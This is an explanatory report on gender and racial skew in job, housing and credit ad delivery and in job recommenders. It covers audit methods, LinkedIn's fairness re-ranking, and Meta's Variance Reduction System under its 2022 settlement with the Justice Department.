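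Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* that the value of a job recommendation depends on how much the job seeker would gain from the job and on the chance that an application succeeds. An application shows only that the person thought applying was worth the effort. Suppose someone is equally likely to apply for two vacancies, but has a 40% chance of getting one and a 10% chance of getting the other. In the paper's model, seeing the first vacancy is worth four times as much, but application data would not show the difference.

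The researchers then tested several ways of ranking vacancies in two randomised experiments with the French public employment service. By their measure of job seekers' welfare, a ranking based on predicted applications did almost as well as one designed to approximate the best possible ranking. Job seekers' behaviour was therefore a fairly good guide to their welfare in this setting, which counts against dismissing the interest defence altogether. However, applying for a job takes more thought than clicking on an ad, so the result supports optimising for completed applications more than optimising for clicks.

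### Jobs that people never saw

Behaviour is even weaker evidence of interest for people who never had the chance to respond, because a platform can treat a lack of exposure as a lack of interest. *FairJob* (2024), which presents a dataset of job-ad clicks, describes how a prediction model can amplify an existing bias when a campaign has under-represented a group that is also less likely to click.

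Clicks also depend on the other items on the screen. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) describes how a system distorts its data when it repeatedly shows an item beside popular alternatives. If women usually see a job ad next to something more eye-catching and men don't, women will click on it less often even if they are just as interested.

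Aleksandra Korolova, who worked on both the 2021 audit and the preference-informed definition, made a similar point in DW's *Study unveils gender bias in Facebook job ads*. She said that users do not tell Facebook that a job interests them, and that Facebook decides for them whether they are likely to engage.

One way round the problem is to ask people directly. Lambrecht and Tucker showed their STEM careers ad to 75 men and 77 women in the United States. They recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, so no delivery software chose who saw the ad. Participants rated how likely they were to click on it, from 1 to 5. Men averaged 2.05 and women 2.11, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, and people may not do what they predict.

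### Which disputes an audit can settle

An outside auditor can test whether qualifications explain the skew if the auditor can find two jobs with similar requirements but different workforces. The 2021 audit makes that explanation unconvincing for the three pairs of jobs it tested on Facebook. Its findings don't extend to the lumber and janitor ads of 2019, because nobody has paired those jobs with similar ones.

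An outside audit cannot determine whether users' interests explain the skew. Imana and colleagues say they could not test whether delivery met the preference-informed standard, because they had no access to users' profiles, interests or browsing. Korolova accepted in The Intercept that past behaviour could explain the skew they found. Click rates cannot resolve the question either, because the optimiser selected the people who saw the ad.

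The platform could also show a job ad to a small random sample of eligible people, so that men and women had the same chance of seeing it, and compare how often each group clicked. For ads that appear together in a banner, *FairJob* recommends the related precaution of evaluating a model only on displays that put the ads in random order. To learn whether the clicks reflected what people wanted, the platform would also need later evidence, such as completed applications, hires or surveys.

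Even perfect data would not settle whether a difference in interest justifies a difference in delivery. Kim and colleagues assume that it does, but accept that fairness may require equal treatment in some legal settings even when people's preferences differ. Korolova objects that if an employer has clearly asked for broad and diverse outreach, and Facebook narrows the audience because of past click rates, Facebook may be overruling the employer to serve its own long-term business interest.

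## Auditing search ads and ranked job lists with test accounts

An auditor who buys an ad can learn who received it, but not what else the platform showed those people. To find out what a user sees, the auditor can pose as one, usually by setting up test accounts that differ in one trait, such as gender, and recording what appears on each. For search ads, the auditor can instead vary the search terms.

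Test accounts also work on systems that don't sell ads, such as a job board's list of recommended vacancies.

### The permutation test

Suppose an auditor suspects that Google shows an ad for well-paid jobs more often to men. The auditor opens eight new browsers with no history and sets the gender to male in four chosen at random and to female in the other four. All eight visit the same job sites and then load the same news page the same number of times.

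| Gender setting | Times the ad appeared in each browser | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 9, 7, 6, 4 | 26 |
| Female | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 8 |

A permutation test measures how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If the gender setting had no effect, each browser would have shown the ad just as often under the other label. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight browsers "male", and only two of them give the male group a total of 26 or more. One is the real labelling, and the other swaps the browser that showed the ad 4 times for the one that showed it 5 times. The probability is 2/70, or 2.9%, which is below the usual 5% threshold. With three browsers of each kind there would be 20 labellings, so even the most extreme result could not get below 5%.

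Test browsers all draw on the same advertisers' budgets, so they are not independent and the Z test does not suit them. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014) instead used a permutation test in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, because it relies only on random assignment. Because ads change over time and their equipment could run only ten browsers at once, they ran the browsers in batches of ten, divided each batch into groups at random, and shuffled the group labels only within a batch.

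### Arrest ads beside people's names

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, varied the search term instead of the account. She collected 2,184 full names of real people whose first names were typical of Black or white Americans, such as DeShawn and Jill. In autumn 2012 she searched for each name on Google and on the Reuters news site, which carried ads supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's cookies before each search.

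Instant Checkmate, a company that sold public records, advertised beside many of the names. Some of its ads were neutral, while others suggested that the person had an arrest record:

| Site | Arrest ads, Black-identifying names | Arrest ads, white-identifying names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 291 of 488 (60%) | 308 of 638 (48%) |
| Google | 335 of 366 (92%) | 53 of 66 (80%) |

Both differences were statistically significant. The ads appeared whether or not the company had an arrest record under that name. The pattern had exceptions, such as Dustin, a typically white name for which 81% of the company's ads on Reuters mentioned an arrest.

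Sweeney could not tell what caused the difference. Google let an advertiser supply several versions of an ad for the same search, and over time it favoured the version that drew the most clicks. Instant Checkmate may have supplied more arrest ads for Black names, or it may have supplied the same ads for all names and users clicked the arrest version more often beside Black names. The company told Sweeney that it gave Google the same text for groups of surnames, without regard to first names. If so, clicks are the likelier cause, but Sweeney had neither the company's instructions to Google nor Google's click records.

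Auditors also can't assign names to people at random, as they can with gender settings. Black-identifying names may be rarer, for example, and Lambrecht and Tucker later found in an experiment that Google took longer to judge ads beside rare names.

### Men, women and "$200k+" jobs

Datta and colleagues built a tool called AdFisher to run such experiments automatically. In May 2014 they used it to set the gender to male in 500 new browsers and to female in another 500. Each browser visited 100 employment websites and then collected ads from the *Times of India* site. Ads from a career-coaching service, which promised executive jobs paying more than $200,000, appeared 1,852 times in the male browsers and 318 times in the female ones.

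The browsers collected hundreds of different ads, and some were bound to appear more often for one gender by chance. To guard against this, Datta and colleagues trained a program on the ads from 900 browsers to predict each browser's gender setting. On the other 100 browsers, it was right 93% of the time. They applied the permutation test to this accuracy, and the probability they report implies that none of a million random relabellings did as well.

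This was one of five experiments on gender, and the other four found no significant difference. In one of those four, the browsers had not visited any job sites first. Another repeated the original set-up in July, when the coaching ads appeared only 48 times. All 48 went to male browsers, but that was too few ads to establish a difference. The May result is therefore weak evidence about job ads in general, although it is strong evidence about one advertiser in that month.

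Again, the researchers could not identify the cause. The coaching service may have targeted men or bid more to reach them. Google's software may have predicted that men were more likely to click, or other advertisers may have outbid the service for ad space shown to women. The test browsers would have recorded the same ads in each case. Datta and colleagues point out that Google and the coaching service each had enough information to investigate the other.

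### Identical job seekers on Chinese job boards

A job board's own software chooses which vacancies to recommend, so an auditor has to separate the effects of fewer parties. In *Measuring Bias in Job Recommender Systems*, Zhang and Kuhn (2025) tested the four largest boards in China, using data from 2020 and 2021. To their knowledge, it is the first audit of job boards' recommendations by outsiders.

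Zhang and Kuhn created 2,240 profiles in pairs. Each pair had the same education, experience, current job and city, and sought the same kind of work, differing only in gender and in a first name to match. They published both profiles at the same moment and immediately recorded which vacancies the job board recommended. They returned three times at two-week intervals, recorded the new recommendations, and had each profile apply to its top ten.

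On average, 87.6% of the vacancies recommended to the man and the woman in a pair were the same. The rest differed in a consistent direction:

| Feature of the vacancies | Gap among jobs that only one of the pair saw | Gap among all recommended jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1.5% higher for men | 0.2% higher for men |
| Experience required | 7.2% more for men | 0.9% more for men |
| Stereotypically female wording | 0.58 standard deviations more for women | 0.07 standard deviations more for women |

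Vacancies shown only to the female account more often mentioned patience, carefulness or a certain appearance, while those shown only to the male account more often mentioned leadership, night work or working under pressure.

The design also shows that the boards' software used gender. The first recommendations appeared before either profile had done anything and before any recruiter could react, so the software could tell the two apart only by gender and first name. Men consistently got the jobs that required more experience, which random variation would not produce. Different lists alone would not be proof, because a board may vary its recommendations at random or spread vacancies among its users. China allows job boards to use gender in this way.

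Many recommenders convert each résumé and vacancy into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank vacancies by how similar their embeddings are to the résumé's. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) points out that if the model behind the embeddings associates an occupation with one gender, the association affects every ranking before any later rule can correct it. Zhang and Kuhn cannot confirm that the Chinese boards work this way, but they trace nearly all of the gaps to how the boards match profiles with vacancies.

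There was less evidence of feedback. During the first two weeks, when the profiles were inactive but recruiters could find and view them, the share of recommendations unique to one profile rose from 9.7% to 12.2%. It reached 17.6% by the end. The gap in pay did not grow significantly, but the gap in stereotypically female wording did, from about 0.04 to 0.10 standard deviations, partly because the profiles kept applying for whatever the board recommended. If real job seekers ignored such recommendations, that gap might shrink.

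The audit found a small gap in pay, but it only tested what happens to women who already know which job they want. Both profiles in a pair specified the same narrow type of job, so the boards had little opportunity to steer women into lower-paid occupations.

Zhang and Kuhn also raise a version of the interest defence. Their test profiles stated no preference about hours or travel, so the boards were in effect using gender to guess them. This saves time for a woman with typical preferences but makes suitable jobs harder to find for a woman whose preferences differ. Zhang and Kuhn suggest that boards ask job seekers what they want.

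### Asking a chatbot for job suggestions

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on general-purpose AI models. *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes* (2026) gave ChatGPT-5 the profiles of 12 invented men and 12 invented women, all Italian graduates under 35. The jobs and industries the model suggested did not differ significantly by gender, but the adjectives it used to describe the candidates did.

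The first result is weak evidence of equal treatment, because a test with 24 profiles can detect only very large differences. If the model had suggested engineering to eight of the men and four of the women, a permutation test would give a p-value of 0.22, far from significant. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) is a much larger test of how language models screen applicants. It uses 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American vacancies, and the candidates in each pair differ only in their names.

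### How a small gap in score becomes a large gap in attention

People look mostly at the top of a ranked list, whether it lists vacancies or candidates. This tendency, called position bias, can turn a tiny difference in score into a large difference in attention. Suppose a recruiter's search finds five men, each scored at 0.80, and five women, each scored at 0.79. All five men will appear above all five women.

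A common convention gives place *i* in the list a weight of

**1 / log₂(*i* + 1)**

Second place then gets 63% as much attention as first, and tenth place gets 29%. Under these weights, the five men receive 65% of the attention and the women 35%, although their scores differ by only about 1%. If the recruiter stops after five names, the women receive none. The weights are an assumption, not a measurement of what recruiters read, so the exact split would vary between sites.

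### LinkedIn's re-ranking

One remedy is to leave the scores alone and change the order. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how LinkedIn did this in Recruiter, its tool for employers who are looking for candidates. The software first works out the gender mix of everyone who meets the recruiter's search criteria. It then tries to reproduce that mix at every point in the list. If a group makes up a share *p* of the matching candidates, then for the first *k* places:

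**⌊*p* × *k*⌋ ≤ number of people from the group ≤ ⌈*p* × *k*⌉**

The brackets mean rounding down on the left and rounding up on the right. The software fills one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its highest-scoring remaining candidate gets the place. Otherwise the place goes to the highest-scoring candidate from any group that is still below its maximum.

In the example, each gender's share is one half. A man takes first place because he has the higher score, and a woman takes second because the first two places must include at least one woman. The list keeps alternating, and the women's share of attention rises from 35% to 45%. It does not reach 50% because a man comes first in every pair. *How Fair is Fairness-aware Representative Ranking and Methods for Fair Ranking* (2021) likewise argues that preserving each group's proportion is not enough to make a ranking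 fair.

LinkedIn tested its re-ranking system for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, showing re-ranked lists to a randomly chosen half. Re-ranking raised the share of searches in which both genders met their minimum at every point in the list from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the worse-represented gender typically received about 77% of its target share without re-ranking and about 99% with it.

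Neither the number of messages recruiters sent to candidates nor the number that got a positive reply changed significantly, which is good evidence that re-ranking did not make the tool less useful to recruiters. LinkedIn then extended the system to all Recruiter users. Geyik and colleagues report only total messages, which do not show whether recruiters contacted more women. The target also depends on the recruiter's search, so if the search criteria exclude qualified women, the re-ranked list will under-represent them too.

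These results concern searches for candidates, not the delivery of job ads. The 2021 audit found little sign of skew in how LinkedIn delivered those ads.

### Choosing between bought ads and test accounts

| | Buying ads | Using test accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost to the auditor | The ads, such as $50 each in the 2021 job-ad audit | Labour and equipment |
| People in the test | Real users with real histories | Invented users with little or no history |
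| How a platform can stop it | Reject or suspend the ads | Block the accounts |
| What the auditor controls | The ad, its targeting and its budget | The account's traits and behaviour |
| What stays hidden | Users' interests and who was online | Advertisers' targeting and bids |

Test accounts cost the auditor little, but they impose some burden on advertisers and employers. Datta and colleagues estimate that their 21 experiments, which collected more than 600,000 ads, cost advertisers about $400. They kept the figure low by never clicking on an ad. On the Chinese job boards, the invented job seekers sent roughly 67,000 applications to real employers. Zhang and Kuhn consider the burden on recruiters negligible, and note that an audit of only the first recommendations would not need any applications.

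Some of the boards blocked accounts that looked suspicious. Zhang and Kuhn lost about 0.5% of the recommendations they had planned to collect, partly because of these blocks, but the losses did not depend on gender. Auditors may also face legal pressure. Sweeney thanks Harvard's lawyers for making publication possible despite legal threats.

An account with no history is realistic for someone who has just joined a job board, but less so for a long-standing user of Google or Facebook. Datta and colleagues ran all their browsers on one machine and acknowledge that Google might treat such browsers differently from those of ordinary users. Their results show that the gender setting affected the ads in the experiment, but do not measure how large the effect is for the public.

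Auditors can isolate the platform's role in ad discrimination better by buying ads than by using test accounts, because they then know what the advertiser asked for. Matched test accounts work better for job recommenders because they hold qualifications and stated goals constant, which an ad buyer can only approximate by choosing similar jobs. But even the first recommendations an account receives may reflect how earlier job seekers and recruiters behaved, if the job board trained its software on their clicks and applications. Matched accounts can therefore show that gender affects the recommendations, but not how that effect arose.

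Some auditors study real candidates instead. beSpacific's *Auditing for Bias in Resume Search Engines* describes a study that collected the rankings of 855,000 candidates on Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder. Using real candidates is more realistic, but researchers cannot change a candidate's gender to see whether the ranking changes, so they have to compare men and women with similar résumés. Those men and women may still differ in ways the data do not record.

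Researchers get better data when a platform cooperates. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits Barcelona's public employment agency with the agency's help, and *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) uses internal data from the job board Jobindex to compare candidates chosen by recruiters, by software and by both together. But Jobindex's recruiters decide for each vacancy whether to consult the software, often based on the industry and how hard the job seems to fill, so the kind of job could explain a difference between the candidates they choose and those the software recommends. Randomly assigning vacancies to recruiters with or without the software would rule this out.

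## Repairs made by the platform, and how to test them

A platform can try to stop its software from favouring men or women by withholding people's gender from it. In 2019, Facebook withheld gender, age and several other characteristics from one of its targeting tools, but the tool still selected much the same people.

### A tool that could not see gender

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool found users who resembled the people on an advertiser's list. In March 2019, to settle a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others, Facebook agreed to change the tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, looked for similar people without using their age, gender, relationship status, religious or political views, school or ZIP code.

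Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave the old and new versions the same lists of 10,000 New York voters, each with a different share of men. They then showed an ad for Google's search page to the audiences that Facebook built. When the list was all female, viewers were 96.1% female with the old version and 91.2% female with the new one. When the list was all male, viewers were more than 99% male with the old version and more than 95% male with the new one. The two versions also produced very similar audiences from lists of people in a single age group.

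The new version could still pick up gender from its other data. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men follow a certain Facebook page. Predicting someone's gender only from whether they follow that page would be right 60% of the time. With 100 such pages, otherwise unrelated, counting how many of them someone follows raises this to about 98%. Even without predicting gender, the tool would mostly find women when it looked for people who followed the same pages as the women on a list.

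Sapiezynski and colleagues measured the racial makeup of audiences using Facebook's estimates of how many people an ad could reach. They noted how far the estimate fell when they excluded a large list of Black or white voters in North Carolina. A Special Ad audience built from 10,000 Black voters contained about 62% of the reachable Black voters on the lists and 12% of the reachable white voters. The figures for the old version were 61% and 16%. The listed voters were only a small part of each audience, so these results suggest but do not establish a racial skew in the whole audience.

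The researchers also tested the tool as an employer might use it, to find people similar to current staff. They used Facebook as the employer and generated millions of possible staff email addresses, about 11,000 of which matched accounts. When they showed a general job ad to the resulting Special Ad audience, 88% of the people it reached were men, compared with 54% for an audience built from random phone numbers. An employer that trusted the tool to prevent discrimination would have reproduced the make-up of its own workforce.

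A repair had to cover delivery as well as targeting. When the researchers advertised to the Special Ad audience built from random numbers, 72% of the people reached by an ad for supermarket jobs were women, and 66% of those reached by an ad for artificial intelligence jobs were men.

### The 2022 settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with housing discrimination in March 2019, and the company chose to have a federal court decide the case. On 21 June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and filed a settlement. The complaint challenged Meta's targeting options, its lookalike tool and its delivery software. The Justice Department called the suit its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act.

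The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year. Meta also had to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the people who saw each housing ad more closely match the advertiser's eligible audience in sex and estimated race. Meta denied any wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act.

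VRS began operating on US housing ads in January 2023, when the Justice Department announced the numerical targets it had agreed on with Meta. If the two sides had failed to agree, the settlement would have lapsed and the government could have gone back to court. The settlement covered only housing, but Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, reported in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that the company had extended VRS to US job and credit ads by October of that year.

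### From impressions to a compliance target

VRS compares each group's eligible ratio, the baseline described earlier, with its delivery ratio, which is the group's share of the ad's own impressions. The gap between the two sets of ratios is the ad's variance:

**Variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

Suppose the eligible ratios are 50% for men and 50% for women, but men receive 40% of the ad's impressions and women receive 60%. The variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10%. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression counts twice, as a shortfall for men and as a surplus for women. Meta could bring the variance to zero by moving 10% of the ad's total impressions from women to men.

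For race, the formula uses four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and everyone else. Combining them into one number can hide a severe shortfall for a small group. If Black users make up 10% of the baseline but receive none of the impressions, and their share goes to the other groups, the variance is only 10%.

That would be low enough to pass, because the settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads whose variance is at most 10%, or at most 5%, which is called coverage. The targets rose in stages, and the next table lists them for ads with more than 1,000 impressions. The results come from two reports titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023 and 2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance.

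| Measure | Early target | Result, January to April 2023 | Final target | Result, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a second set of slightly lower targets for all ads with at least 300 impressions. Ads with fewer impressions have no target. Even under the final targets, nearly one in five of the larger housing ads could have a racial variance above 10%.

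### How VRS changes a bid

Meta's technical account is Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues' *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The researchers, all at Meta, say they wanted to make access to housing ads more equitable without using any individual's race or gender to rank ads. They chose the eligible audience as the baseline because Meta already restricts targeting for housing ads and its ranking software does not affect who fits an ad's targeting. They also expected ads to remain relevant, since the audience would still reflect the advertiser's choices.

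Timmaraju and colleagues argue that matching the baseline gives everyone who qualifies for an ad an equal chance of seeing it, if everyone who fits the targeting counts as qualified. This claim is too strong, because VRS balances groups' shares of impressions, but the optimiser can still show the ad more often to the people in each group who are predicted to click.

VRS works by multiplying the advertiser's bid. In the technical paper's version of the auction, an ad's score is what an impression is worth to the advertiser plus an amount for quality, and VRS changes only the first part:

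**Score = advertiser's bid × VRS multiplier + quality**

Suppose a flat rental ad bids 2 cents for an impression and has a quality score worth half a cent, while the best rival scores 3 cents in total. The rental ad scores 2.5 cents and loses. Its bid needs a multiplier of (3 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25 to tie, and a multiplier of 1.5 would raise its score to 3.5 cents, enough to win. Meta uses two fixed multipliers rather than calculating a new one for each auction. One raises bids and is large enough that a housing ad would have ranked first in about 40% of past auctions. The other lowers bids.

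VRS decides whether to raise a bid based on whether each group has so far received more or less than its share of the ad's impressions, and on an embedding that summarises the possible viewer's past behaviour. Meta leaves race and gender out of the data used to produce the embedding. During training, the software was rewarded when an ad went to a member of an under-served group and penalised when it went to a member of an over-served group. It received only noisy totals for batches of impressions, so it had to learn which kinds of embedding tended to go with which result.

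VRS therefore depends on the same correlations that made Special Ad Audiences fail. If a person's behaviour revealed nothing about their race or gender, VRS could not choose which people to raise bids for. But with VRS, Meta measures the resulting audience and corrects it, whereas with Special Ad Audiences it only removed some inputs.

VRS handles race and gender in separate parts of its software and raises a bid only if both parts signal an increase. If an ad has reached too few women and too few Black people, VRS would ideally raise the bid for a Black woman but not for a Black man or a white woman. This restriction makes it harder to correct both shortfalls quickly.

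In a two-week randomised test on Meta's platforms, a version of the repair that could only raise bids cut by 30% the number of housing ads with a racial variance above 10%, and a version that could also lower bids cut it by 54%. For gender, the reductions were 54% and 76%. The results don't include how many people saw the ads or what they cost. Those figures matter because lowering a bid takes an ad away from the over-served group without necessarily showing it to anyone else.

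### What the reviewer checks

Under the settlement, Meta proposed a reviewer, the government had to consent, and the court would have chosen one if they could not agree. Meta pays the fees of the reviewer, Guidehouse, and every four months sends it one record for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. The record contains the impression totals used to calculate each group's eligible and delivery ratios, along with the variance.

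Guidehouse recalculates the variance and coverage from these totals. Its coverage figures matched Meta's exactly in both periods above, which confirms that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. The match is little evidence that the totals are right, since both calculations start from the same numbers.

To examine earlier steps in the process, Guidehouse invented a set of users and ads and had Meta's system process them. The results depended partly on differential privacy, which adds random noise to totals so that nobody can work out facts about an individual. The average variance was 6.7% with the noise and 5.0% without it. When Meta processed the same data 30 times, the variance of one ad ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, even though the same users saw it each time.

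On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse, because random errors tend to create a gap where there was none. In the test, it reduced the share of ads within the 10% limit from 96% to 85%. But Guidehouse found in its 2024 report that noise could make the results look better if many ads had few impressions or had a variance just above a limit. It concluded that neither condition affected its verdict for that period.

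Guidehouse also found that the results changed with the probability threshold Meta uses to assign someone to a racial group. It accepted Meta's threshold of 50% as standard practice. But errors in estimating race from surnames and addresses usually make a skew look smaller, so the true racial variance of housing ads may be higher than reported.

### Running the same ad with and without VRS

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues tested VRS without data from inside Meta. An advertiser switches VRS on by labelling an ad as housing. Leaving the label off a real housing ad breaks Meta's rules, but Meta does not seem to reject other ads that carry it. The researchers therefore ran ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services, each once with the housing label and once without.

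The two copies ran at the same time for 24 hours with a budget of $20 each, and the ads averaged about 1,500 impressions. Each copy had its own list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and gender, so that the copies would not compete for the same people. With six ads, separate tests for race and gender, and three repetitions, there were 36 pairs.

Racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests without VRS and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. Gender variance was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 gender tests without VRS, so there was less to correct.

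The race result is strong evidence that VRS works as Meta intended. The researchers took people's race from voter records, so the improvement cannot be an artefact of Meta's estimates. They estimated the eligible ratio from the ads that ran with VRS, which places those ads close to the baseline almost by definition, but their check against matched accounts shows that any error in the estimate is too small to account for the improvement. However, the comparison does not separate the effect of VRS from any other effect the housing label might have on delivery.

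Ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people on average for the same budget, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. Any single pair of ads could differ by chance or because the two lists attracted different rival advertisers, so the averages are more reliable than individual results.

Higher costs are expected because VRS raises bids in auctions that the ad would otherwise lose, often ones where rivals bid more or the platform expects less interest. But splitting each budget between demographic groups reached more people than VRS did, so a fairer audience does not have to cost this much.

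### Job and credit ads

Imana and colleagues next declared the hair-product ad as a job ad, then as a credit ad. Black users received 60% to 65% of the ad's impressions without VRS, 55% to 60% with the job and credit labels, and about 43% to 44% with the housing label. With the job and credit labels, the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing ads and was not much lower than without VRS.

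This was only one ad, run three times under each label, and the researchers compared it with housing runs from the earlier experiment. The difference is still large for what Meta describes as an extension of the same system. Meta has published no coverage targets for job or credit ads, and the settlement does not require any. An employer therefore can't assume that VRS will balance a job ad just because it balances housing ads.

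The same experiment shows that VRS does not favour disadvantaged groups. Without the housing label, the hair-product ad reached mostly Black women, so adding the label reduced the number of Black users who saw it. VRS would also reduce the number of Black users who see a housing ad that Meta would otherwise show mostly to them.

### Meeting the target without helping anyone

Imana and colleagues also examined the settlement's wording and found that Meta could meet its targets without giving more people access to housing ads. They do not show that Meta has tried to exploit this.

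The settlement's variance measure counts impressions, so an ad can have zero variance even if it reaches far more people in one group than another. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If the baseline is half men and half women, the variance is zero. They recommend measuring the number of people reached instead.

**Exempting the largest campaigns.** Each ad counts equally towards coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. The race target lets 19% of the larger housing ads exceed the 10% limit, and these could be the biggest campaigns. To see how much this could matter, the researchers used public data on about 33,000 American political ads with a total of 1.3 billion impressions. The largest 19% of these ads held 78.9% of the impressions, whereas a random 19% would hold about 19%.

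Political ads stand in for housing ads here, because Meta does not publish the same data for housing ads. Guidehouse's figures give a small reason to doubt that Meta is neglecting larger campaigns. In 2024, coverage for race was 85.5% among ads with more than 1,000 impressions and 83.8% among all ads with at least 300. But an ad with 2,000 impressions is still small, and results could be poor among the few very large campaigns. Imana and colleagues suggest separate targets for campaigns of different sizes, which would settle whether Meta is neglecting the larger ones.

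**Levelling down.** A platform can also reach equality by giving the better-served group less, with no gain to the other. Suppose an ad makes 600 impressions on men and 400 on women, and the baseline is half and half. The platform could raise the women's figure to 600 or cut the men's to 400. Both changes reduce the variance from 10% to zero, and the settlement treats them alike, although the second takes 200 impressions from men and gives women no more.

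Something like this happened with the hair-product ad. In four of the six comparisons with VRS, the ad reached fewer people in both groups being compared (Black and white people, or men and women). In a fifth, reach fell sharply in one group without a similar gain in the other. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, since the original miscalculated the results for men. Six comparisons of a single ad can't show how often VRS has this effect on housing campaigns.

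To prevent levelling down, Imana and colleagues propose that VRS should not reduce an ad's total impressions. This would require higher bids for the more expensive impressions, and they suggest that Meta could share the cost with the advertiser by changing how it ranks or prices these ads.

### What more access would allow

The settlement lets the reviewer, Guidehouse, request more than Meta's regular records, and the court decides if Meta refuses. But Guidehouse can request only information needed to check the agreed targets, which don't cover cost or how many people an ad reached. Because it receives no cost data, it could meet all its obligations without noticing that housing ads had become more expensive.

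The simplest improvement would be to have a reviewer run its own test ads. Imana and colleagues did this with an ordinary advertising account. A reviewer with Meta's records could also check whether Meta's count of Black and white viewers agrees with voter records. At present, a disagreement would be hard to interpret because Meta could attribute it to privacy noise. The researchers therefore want Meta to disclose how much noise it adds and prove that it applied the noise correctly. They also question the need for some of it, since anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can estimate their race the same way.

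A more ambitious proposal is to let auditors query the scores that decide the auction, with safeguards for users' privacy. An auditor could then compare the estimated action rates that Meta assigned to men and women for the same ad. Rival advertisers could not cause a difference between those rates, so the auditor could distinguish skew caused by Meta's estimates from skew caused by competing bids, which outsiders usually cannot do.

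Imana and colleagues also suggest letting users turn off personalised ranking for housing, job and credit ads while keeping it for other products. This would let people who distrust Meta's predictions avoid them, but it would not address the price of reaching different groups.

### After June 2026

The settlement ran for four years from 27 June 2022. Meta's duty to operate VRS, the court's authority to enforce it, and the government's promise not to sue Meta again over the same allegations all lasted only for that term. The two sides could have asked the court to change the agreement, but there appears to be no public record that they extended it, or of what happened to VRS after 27 June 2026.

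The official pages do little to clarify whether VRS is still in use. The Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, dates from January 2025 and lists five reports by the reviewer, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. According to Austin's page, further reports would appear there, but its latest dated update is from December 2023. In July 2026 it had no notice that VRS had ended or would continue. As of May 2026, Meta's rules for housing, job and financial ads still restricted targeting but did not mention VRS.

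Without a statement from Meta, an outsider could check for VRS by repeating the paired test. The hair-product ad would be a good choice because the housing label cut the Black share of its audience sharply, from 60% or more to about 43%. Three pairs at $20 an ad would cost $120. If the audiences of the labelled and unlabelled copies no longer differed, Meta had most likely switched VRS off or weakened it, but the auditor would first have to check that the unlabelled ad still reached a skewed audience.

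## Repairs by advertisers and in auction design

An advertiser who can't rely on the platform to balance an audience can try to balance it with a budget split, which replaces one campaign with several, each aimed at one demographic group and given its own budget. In a campaign aimed at women, the delivery optimiser still decides which women see the ad, but it can't spend that campaign's budget on men.

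### Why equal budgets do not give equal audiences

Take an advertiser with $100 who wants men and women to see an ad equally often. If 1,000 impressions cost $8 for men and $10 for women, two budgets of $50 buy more impressions for men. To get equal numbers, the advertiser has to divide the money in proportion to each group's target share multiplied by its price:

**Group's budget = total budget × (target share × price) ÷ sum of (target share × price) over all groups**

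| Division of $100 | Men's budget | Women's budget | Men's impressions | Women's impressions | Male share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budgets | $50.00 | $50.00 | 6,250 | 5,000 | 56% |
| Equal impressions | $44.44 | $55.56 | 5,556 | 5,556 | 50% |

The balanced version reduces the advertiser's total impressions by about 1%. But prices vary with rivals' bids, and a larger budget for reaching women pushes the ad into more expensive auctions, so the advertiser has to keep checking the results and moving money between the campaigns.

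### Recruiting voters in two cities

To split a budget between groups, an advertiser must also be able to target them. *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes* (Gelauff, Goel and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Durham and Greensboro, North Carolina, where residents were voting on which public projects to fund. The cities wanted the voters recruited through Facebook ads to match the local population by race and age. A survey after voting showed who had responded to each campaign.

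In Durham, the researchers first used Facebook's own categories, such as an interest in African American culture. Only 21% of the voters from that campaign were African American, compared with 37% of the city's population. If every available campaign falls short of a group's share of the population, no way of splitting the budget between them can reach that share. The targeted campaign also produced fewer African American votes per dollar than one aimed at the whole city.

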